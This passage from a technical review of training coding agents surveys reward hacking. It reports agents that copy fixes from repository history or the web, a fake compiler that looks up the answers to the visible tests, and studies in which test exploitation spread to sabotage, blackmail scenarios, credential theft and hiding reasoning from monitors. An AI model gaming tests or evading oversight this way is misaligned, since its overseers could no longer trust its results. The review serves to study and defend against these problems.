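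The comparison with the gold patch also revealed three false positives among the 14 tasks that at first looked vulnerable to Sonnet 4. In those three, the tests had accepted only the correct fix, which the model had written despite its instructions.

In the second part, Rajan examined patches that had passed the tests. Models had submitted them while trying to solve the task, in sessions that other projects had used or released as training data.

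| Source of the passing patches | Patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith sessions | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym sessions | 485 | 5.4% |
| NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

One of the wrong patches loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded. Another treated the exact input in the test as a special case. Language models made the final judgements, and the SWE-smith rate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined the reviews. The first two samples left out patches identical to the gold patch, which makes their rates slightly too high.

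Wrong patches therefore seem much rarer in practice than the number of weak tests would suggest. The same is true of the DeepSWE benchmark, where attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that passed. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks, even though engineers had spent 404 hours repairing the benchmark.

These figures come from finished models, and reinforcement learning could raise the rate by repeatedly rewarding wrong patches that pass the tests. The danger is greatest when one shortcut works on many tasks, such as a way to find the developers' answer, which can work on almost all of them. A partial fix for one bug may teach the model little about the next.

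### Large programs that work only one feature at a time

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a specification and tests for individual features. Hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

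Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. The gap was larger for bigger programs, and its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent may simply have failed to build something difficult, but in training, a reward based on the visible tests would still give that database a perfect score.

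In the clearest exploit, an agent wrote a fake C compiler that looked up the expected results for the visible tests in a table instead of compiling anything. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the fake one had a higher visible score. The experiment didn't update the model's weights, but reinforcement learning that used the same score as its reward would also favour the fake compiler.

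Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but widened it for the C compiler by 25 points. More tests can show an agent what is missing, but they only help if the agent is able to build it.

### Looking up the fix

Repository tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed, so the answer can often be found. Liu and colleagues compared 60 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks with open access and 60 in isolation, which removed the repository's later history and blocked the internet. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B.

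| Result | Open access | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that solved the task | 39 (65%) | 30 (50%) |
| Attempts that looked up the answer | 19 | 0 |

The agent looked up 19 answers, but isolation lowered the number of solved tasks by only nine, so the agent could probably have solved about half of the 19 by itself. The size of the drop is uncertain because each setting had only 60 attempts.

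Cursor's audit covers stronger models and more tasks. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a language model read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum reasoning effort. The auditing model could see the issue and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed. It found that the agent had taken the fix from a public website in 57% of attempts and from the repository's history in 9%. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

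Jain then ran several models again with a fresh history and with internet access limited to a few sites for installing software:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, standard | SWE-Bench Pro, restricted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 point |

The 63% figure overstates how much Opus 4.8's score depended on retrieving fixes. If the audited attempts had the same success rate as in the table, the model retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. It could therefore solve most of those tasks without the answer, and may have searched because searching was easier.

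The audit is limited because Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt, as instructions to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to look up the answer. The restrictions block legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, so copied fixes may not explain the whole gap. Some of the containers predated a repair that removed future history from SWE-bench. Cursor has an interest in the conclusion because it prefers its own private benchmark, but its model had the largest gap.

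Looking up answers is even more harmful in training, because the model can learn to do it. Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing the repositories' later history. About 5% of attempts searched that history at update 10, and 99% did by update 200. These searches raised the average reward by 0.30. Developers can correct an inflated benchmark score by testing the agent again in a better sandbox, but they have to retrain a model that has learned to look up answers.

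### Does the habit spread beyond coding?

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models trained to exploit coding rewards also misbehaved in other situations. The models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims, according to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

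Jose and Stastny reproduced this spread of misbehaviour in a smaller experiment. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. Hints in the prompt described ways to pass anyway, as in one of Anthropic's set-ups. They then placed the trained models in invented workplace scenarios, such as one where the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system. Models that had learned to exploit the tests misbehaved more often than models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes.

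In some training runs, a prompt stating that passing the tests was the only goal and that exploiting them was acceptable in this case prevented most of the spread. These models exploited the tests just as much, but otherwise misbehaved about as rarely as models that had never learned to exploit them. The result of this method, called inoculation prompting, suggests that the spread depends partly on whether the model treats the exploit as a violation. Training the model beforehand on 56,000 invented documents with a similar message led it to give answers approving of reward hacking, but it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents.

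Other researchers found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the earlier results with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models reliably learned to exploit the rewards, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent, and inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports exploitation without severe misbehaviour elsewhere. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to exploitation, either. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the first attempts to produce it in Qwen 3 models failed.

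A larger experiment at Anthropic found severe misbehaviour, but mainly where the model could earn a higher score. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. When a scenario had no clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself.

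This differs from the 2025 results, in which the models did sabotage safety research. Qi and colleagues describe a model that pursues the score by almost any means. This behaviour is narrower than general hostility but still dangerous, and it is hard to detect because ordinary alignment tests often have no grader for the model to satisfy.

The experiments used many exploitable tasks or told the models about the loopholes, so they don't show how much misbehaviour an ordinary training run would produce. The exploits were also ones that a model can recognise as cheating. An honest partial fix that happens to pass a weak test isn't cheating, and none of these studies shows that rewarding it has the same effect.

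A small number of clear examples may be enough to teach a model to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) let models either solve arithmetic puzzles or tamper with the program that checked the answers. When 1% of the sessions in the imitation data contained cheating, the models learned to cheat, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit and spread it to other tasks. Teams that train on recorded sessions therefore need to check how each session passed as well as whether it passed.

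### Which defences are worth using?

Isolation should come first, because it takes little effort and removes a shortcut that can work on almost every task. But it makes some tasks impossible to grade. Liu and colleagues had to exclude nine SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests need the internet. Isolation can also fail without a visible error. One of the team's runs continued for 240 updates before they noticed that the later history was still there. They now check that the history is gone instead of assuming the removal command worked.

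Isolation doesn't help when the tests are wrong, and better tests are hard to write. In Rajan's audit, 65 of the 105 model-written tests that ran properly failed on the gold patch, so they would have penalised a correct solution. After those were discarded, a language model judged whether the remaining tests blocked particular wrong patches. It was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that could be checked by running the tests. A new test should therefore be run to confirm that it passes on the gold patch and fails on the wrong patch it is meant to catch. Liu and colleagues checked all their strengthened tests against the gold patch, but they added the second check later and ran it on only 20 tasks, so some of their tests may still accept the wrong patches that prompted the changes.

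Audits of the agent's sessions can find problems that nobody anticipated, and they need to continue during training because the agent keeps finding new ones. *Avalon-M1* audited its environments before training, then made 305 more fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Auditing models make mistakes, so their reports are more useful for finding faults to repair than as a reward. Once a fault is repaired, the agent can't exploit it in later attempts.

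Penalties are the least reliable of these defences. Rogero reports that penalising particular patterns of behaviour reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. If the penalty depends on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep exploiting the task. A penalty is safer when a program can check the violation directly, such as an edit to a forbidden file, but it is usually better to prevent the edit altogether.

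Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the damage from exploits that the other defences miss. Jose and Stastny warn that it may speed up reward hacking, and an agent that passes the tests by exploiting a task still hasn't learned to fix the bug.

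## Does the skill carry over beyond the training tasks?

Reward can rise during training because the agent has become better at repairing software, or only because it has adapted to its training tasks and tools. Testing the agent on other work can show which happened. The test closest to the training tasks is a new bug in a similar project. Other programming languages, harnesses and kinds of agent work are further away, and mathematics is the furthest.

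### Bugs newer than the model

Golubev and colleagues tested their agent on SWE-rebench tasks from May and June 2025, which they had kept out of training. They started from a model released in 2024, so its original training data can't have included the fixes.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% ± 0.2 | 14.5% ± 1.3 | 14.6% ± 1.0 |
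| After fine-tuning on its own successes | 20.5% ± 0.4 | 22.5% ± 1.2 | 21.0% ± 1.5 |
| After the first reinforcement stage | 35.7% ± 0.3 | 36.5% ± 1.6 | 31.2% ± 0.8 |
| After the second reinforcement stage | 39.0% ± 0.5 | 35.0% ± 1.5 | 31.7% ± 1.3 |

The ± figures are standard errors over ten runs. The agent more than doubled its starting score in both months, so training helped with new bugs. Reinforcement learning added 12.5 points in May and 10.7 in June, less than the 18.5 it added on Verified.

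The second stage accounts for part of that difference. It raised the Verified score by 3.3 points, but the changes on the fresh tasks were within error, a fall of 1.5 points in May and a rise of 0.5 in June. The team used 50 of the Verified issues to track progress during training, which could have biased their choices in favour of that benchmark. The fresh sets are also small. The pass@10 scores are consistent with about 40 tasks a month, so a real gain of 3.3 points would be little more than one extra task in each set. The standard errors also leave out chance variation in which tasks each month contained. The second stage may therefore have helped with new bugs by an amount too small for this test to detect.

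### Answers the model may remember

Fresh tasks matter because the fixes for SWE-bench have been public for years. Language models are trained on large collections of text and code, including GitHub, so a model's training data may include the repaired version of a file it is later tested on. In the page-counting example, such a model could write `max(1, ...)` from memory and score 1 without trying an empty search or finding the bug itself.

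OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in 2026 for two reasons. For some tasks, leading models could reproduce details of the gold patch or the issue from memory. OpenAI also audited tasks that its own model often failed and found serious faults in more than half of them, such as tests that reject correct patches. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect what a model saw in training, or how well it guesses what a faulty test requires.

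Comparing the same model before and after training may not cancel out the effect of memory. A model that can't write valid commands can't apply a fix it remembers. Once training has taught it the commands, it can apply that fix, and the gain looks like better debugging.

Developers can at least keep benchmark answers out of the data they add themselves. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a 106-billion-parameter model trained at Amazon. For each benchmark item, they picked about 20 eight-word phrases and removed any training example that contained at least half of them. This removed 3,321 examples that matched Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. All of them came from a single synthetic collection. Another 11,874 examples matched a SWE-bench task, but only because that task contains common testing code, so the team kept them. This kind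 of filter can't remove benchmark answers from the model's original pretraining data.

Benchmarks that require new work avoid the problem of memorised answers more thoroughly. The tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark are original features, so there is no merged pull request for a model to remember. Mehta and colleagues also collected their training tasks before the benchmark's release. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain their gain of at least 12 points on it.

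### Other projects and other languages

The skill seems to carry over to unfamiliar projects with little difficulty. Together AI left the SWE-bench repositories out of DeepSWE's training tasks, so the agent's whole 19-point gain was on projects it hadn't trained on. Even the self-play model, which had learned from tests instead of written issues, improved on human-written issues.

Programming languages give a sharper test. Liu and colleagues trained only on Python tasks, then scored their agents on all of SWE-Bench Pro V2 and on its Python part:

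| Agent | All languages | Gain | Python only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, unchanged R2E-Gym tasks | 37.9% → 60.5% | 22.6 | 46.6% → 64.8% | 18.2 |
| 4B, curated tasks | 37.9% → 59.7% | 21.8 | 46.6% → 68.1% | 21.5 |
| 9B, curated tasks | 48.8% → 70.2% | 21.4 | 56.5% → 74.9% | 18.4 |

The gain on the whole benchmark, which includes the Python tasks, was at least as large as the gain in Python, so the gain in the other languages must have been slightly larger. Python scores started higher and had less room to rise, but the results are similar when measured as the share of failures that training removed. With curated tasks, that share was 35% overall and 40% in Python for the 4B model, and 42% for both in the 9B model.

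The skill probably carries over between languages because much of the work is the same in each. An agent searches a Go project, reproduces a bug and reruns the tests in much the same way as in Python, and the base model had already learned Go's syntax in pretraining. Compared with the unchanged tasks, the curated set raised the 4B model's Python score by 3.3 points but lowered its overall score by 0.8. This may mean that better Python tasks help mainly with Python, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

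SWE-Bench Pro covers only four popular languages, while *Kimi-Dev* (2025) tested its model on 300 tasks in nine languages, including Rust, PHP and C++. It first trained the model on the separate steps of a repair, through imitation and reinforcement learning, and then trained it to work as an agent using SWE-smith sessions. The first stage helped the model generalise, especially when the second used few agent sessions. *Kimi-Dev* leaves the search for more robust generalisation to future work.

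Benchmark quality also affects measured transfer, because tasks that no reasonable patch can pass hide improvement and memorised tasks can exaggerate it. Liu and colleagues' 9B agent gained only 7.7 points on the first release of SWE-Bench Pro, but 21.4 on the second, which has repaired tests.

### A different harness

Kim and colleagues trained FrogNano in Leaf, a harness with five tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files, and for running commands. They then tested it in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell.

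| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf (used in training) | 39.4% | 61.5% | 22.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 43.8% | 56.4% | 12.6 |

A little over half of the gain from training in Leaf carried over to mini-SWE-agent. The model did better in mini-SWE-agent than in Leaf before training but worse afterwards, so part of what it learned was how to use Leaf. It also learned to use turns somewhat more economically outside Leaf, as the share of attempts that ran out of turns in mini-SWE-agent fell from 31.6% to 9.8%.

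Small models may be more sensitive to the harness than large ones. In an early test, the untrained 4B model solved 37.2% of issues in Leaf but 8.3% in R2E-Gym's harness, where about 96% of its attempts reached the turn limit. MiniMax-M2.5, a much larger model, solved 66.5% in both harnesses.

Mehta and colleagues trained the trillion-parameter model in a harness that had only a shell, but it also did well with unfamiliar tools. In Terminus 2, a harness it had never used, it solved 82.0% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with a published 67.4% for the untrained model. Its gain on SWE-Marathon came in Claude Code, another new harness. *ReTerm* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks with an emphasis on recovering from mistakes. The trained model beat the original in all four harnesses tested, three of which were new to it.

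### Does it help to train in several harnesses?

If part of the skill is specific to one harness, an obvious remedy is to train in several. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5,543 recorded sessions from four harnesses.

They also compared two ways of calculating advantages. Suppose every attempt at the page bug succeeds in one harness and fails in another. If training compares attempts only within each harness, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If it pools the attempts, successful sessions get a positive advantage and failed ones a negative one. Pooling uses more of the data, since 55% of the sessions had zero advantage without it. But the model may then learn to imitate the habits of the easier harness instead of learning to fix the bug.

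Neither method raised scores much. The average gain in the four training harnesses was 0.5 points without pooling and 0.8 with it. In a fifth harness, scores changed by -0.03 and +0.13 points, both consistent with zero. The choice of harness affected scores far more, with averages ranging from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands.

Le and colleagues' training produced hardly any skill to transfer, so the results aren't evidence that skills don't transfer between harnesses. The model solved few issues and trained on a fixed set of sessions instead of learning from its latest mistakes. Its behaviour also barely changed. The mix of searching, editing and testing differed at least 59 times as much between two harnesses as it did before and after pooled training in the same harness. The experiment also can't show whether training in a variety of harnesses helped, because it had no version trained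 in a single harness for comparison.

Wei, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBandit*, obtained larger effects with a 2-billion-parameter model on general agent tasks. Their scheduler uses one harness for each update and chooses it by two measures. The first is the average size of the advantages, which is near zero when there is little to learn. The second is how well an update from harness $h$ agrees with recent updates from the others:

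$$T_h = \frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{j \ne h} \cos(g_h, \bar g_j).$$

$H$ is the number of harnesses, $g_h$ is the direction in which the current batch would change the weights, and $\bar g_j$ is a running average of that direction for harness $j$. The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way and negative when they conflict. The scheduler puts the two measures on the same scale, averages them, and favours harnesses with high scores.

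The first benchmark below runs in a harness used in training, and the second in a new one. Scores go from 0 to 1.

| Training | PinchBench, familiar harness | ClawEval, new harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.330 | 0.534 |
| Two harnesses, mixed | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| Six harnesses, mixed | 0.331 | 0.510 |
| Six harnesses, scheduled | 0.506 | 0.556 |

Training in two harnesses raised the model's score by half in one of them but lowered it in a harness not used in training. Testing only in the familiar harness would not have revealed the loss. Adding four more harnesses without a schedule eliminated the gain on PinchBench and still left the model below its starting score on ClawEval.

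The scheduled version was the only one to improve on both benchmarks, but its gain in the new harness was just 0.022. It also differs from the six-harness mixture in two ways, because the scheduler chooses the harness and limits each batch to one harness. Either difference could explain the improvement.

Some developers avoid much of the problem by training in the harness that their customers use. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in the production harness, with the same tools and message format. Before that stage, the models imitated sessions from several other harnesses, and this variety improved generalisation in the developers' internal evaluations. This approach seems sensible for a company that supplies both the model and the harness, because the expensive stage of training uses the same tools as its customers.

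### Terminal work and other agent tasks

Command-line tasks use many of the same skills as repository work, but the result may be a repaired server or a processed dataset instead of a patch. Mehta and colleagues included 700 such tasks in training, so a better score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 shows transfer to new tasks of a familiar kind. Terminal-Bench 3 is harder and also covers hardware, media and science. The untrained model solved one of its 74 tasks, and the trained model solved eight of the 66 attempts that ran properly. On Terminal-Bench 4, a revision of the same benchmark, the number of tasks solved rose from none to five out of 66.

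Two of the tasks suggest that the ability to devise tests carried over. One was to write a program that solves physical equations in two dimensions, with no reference solution to compare against. The untrained model assumed that the problem was one-dimensional and tested its program on data based on the same assumption, so the test couldn't expose the mistake. The trained model first picked a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and checked whether its program recovered it. This revealed an instability, which the model fixed before submitting. On the other task, the trained model checked a hardware design for a games console, instruction by instruction, against an emulator it had written in Python.

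The training set contained no equation solvers or hardware emulators. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned a way of finishing work rather than knowledge of new subjects. They chose their examples from tasks that the model solved only after training, which biases the evidence towards that conclusion. However, the conclusion is consistent with the rise in self-testing that Mehta and Chen counted in Nemotron. Bad habits can also carry over, as the spread of reward hacking showed.

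Other results suggest that skill carries over between repository and terminal tasks in both directions. FrogNano, trained only on repository tasks, solved 31.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B, from the same family and more than twice the size, solved 20.2% in *ReTerm*'s harness. The harnesses differ, so this is only indirect evidence. Conversely, *ReTerm*'s terminal training raised the 9B model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 45.2% to 58.4%. Liu and colleagues measured 56.2% for the same untrained model in their harness, so part of the gain may come from learning to use *ReTerm*'s harness.

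Even training on office work may improve a model's software engineering. Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier project by their own group in which training a model on long office tasks, with no software engineering, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. In all these tasks, an agent does better if it keeps track of a request over many steps and checks the result, which may be why training on one helps with another.

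### Mathematics and general knowledge

The boldest claim about transfer comes from the original SWE-RL, which ran no tests. Wei and colleagues reported that training on software issues alone had improved general reasoning, and that supervised fine-tuning had made the same model worse on average. These are their results, with one answer to each question:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama-3.3-70B | After supervised fine-tuning | After SWE-RL |
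|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, instructions | Using libraries | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completion | Using libraries | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval-I | Working out a function's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval-O | Working out a function's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict | Competition mathematics | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
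| MATH, lenient | The same answers, marked less strictly | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The 10.5-point gain in mathematics comes mostly from formatting. The prompt specifies a final line that begins with "Answer:", and strict marking accepts only that format. Lenient marking also accepts a boxed answer, which is common in mathematics. This raises the original model's score from 63.2 to 70.9 and leaves the SWE-RL model's unchanged, so the gain shrinks to 2.8 points. The apparent damage from supervised fine-tuning also disappears, with a 9.2-point loss becoming a 0.8-point gain.

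The largest remaining gains are on CRUXEval, where the model has to work out what a short program does, a task close to what it practised during training. The supervised model gained nearly as much on the output questions, so this improvement doesn't seem to require reinforcement learning. The results for library use didn't change, and the gain on HumanEval+ is about six problems out of 164.

The results better support the more modest claim that SWE-RL did no harm. The SWE-RL model matched or beat the original model on every benchmark in the table. The supervised model did worse than the original on short functions, library use and general knowledge, even though its training data included general examples meant to prevent this. Reinforcement learning may disturb other abilities less because the model learns from text it wrote itself, which is close to its usual output.

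Later work with real test results repeats the lack of harm but not the gain in mathematics. Chang and colleagues trained their model in eight stages and measured it before and after a stage of about 4,000 terminal and repository tasks, with passing tests as the reward:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.8% | 40.2% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 87.6% | 87.4% |
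| IFEval (following instructions) | 96.2% | 95.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 73.4% | 75.6% |

Scores for mathematics and instruction following stayed flat. The LiveCodeBench score rose by 2.3 points, but it had risen by 2.2 in the previous stage, when the model practised tasks such as creating a playlist through database tools. The later rise may therefore have little to do with training on repositories.

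This isn't a strict test of the original claim. Chang and colleagues ended the stage when their computing budget ran out, and its effect was small even on SWE-bench Verified. Their model had also already been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, whereas the model SWE-RL started from had not. If SWE-RL's small gain in mathematics came from learning to reason at greater length, a model that already does so would have little left to gain. So far, there is no good evidence that training on bug fixing makes a modern reasoning model better at mathematics.

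### What the model forgets

Training can also cost the model skills it used to have, including ones it learned earlier in the same run. Liu and colleagues' 4B model, for example, got worse at mastered tasks after they had retired them, while the 9B model barely did. Samples of 300 retired tasks from each collection show the same pattern:

| Source of the mastered tasks | 4B, update 350 | 4B, update 500 | 9B, update 350 | 9B, update 500 |
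|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The 4B model lost 10 to 12 points in every collection, which suggests a general decline rather than trouble with one kind of task. Using the larger model may not fully prevent this, because Liu and colleagues' final 9B agent also lost 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified in the 200 updates after its best score.

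The training reward still counted every retired task as solved. By update 450, retired tasks made up 48% of the 4B model's tasks, so if the model could now solve only 85% of them, the reward would overstate its success rate by about 7 points. Periodically returning some retired tasks to the training set would reveal any forgetting and might prevent some of it.

Later training on other tasks may also undo a gain. The coding stage raised Chang and colleagues' model from 65.6% to 67.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but after two more stages, one for web search and one for answer quality, its score was back to 65.6%. The drop is only 11 issues, so it could be chance, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose over the same two stages.

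FrogNano often made several tool calls in one turn during its second round of training, but by the end it did so in only 1.7% of its turns. Kim and colleagues restored this behaviour by fine-tuning the final model on successful sessions from different rounds, with extra weight on the second. The rate rose to 17.7% and the average session shortened from 53.5 steps to 36.6, but the score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 61.5% to 59.6%. A different mixture, drawn mostly from the final model's own sessions, raised the score to 62.3%.
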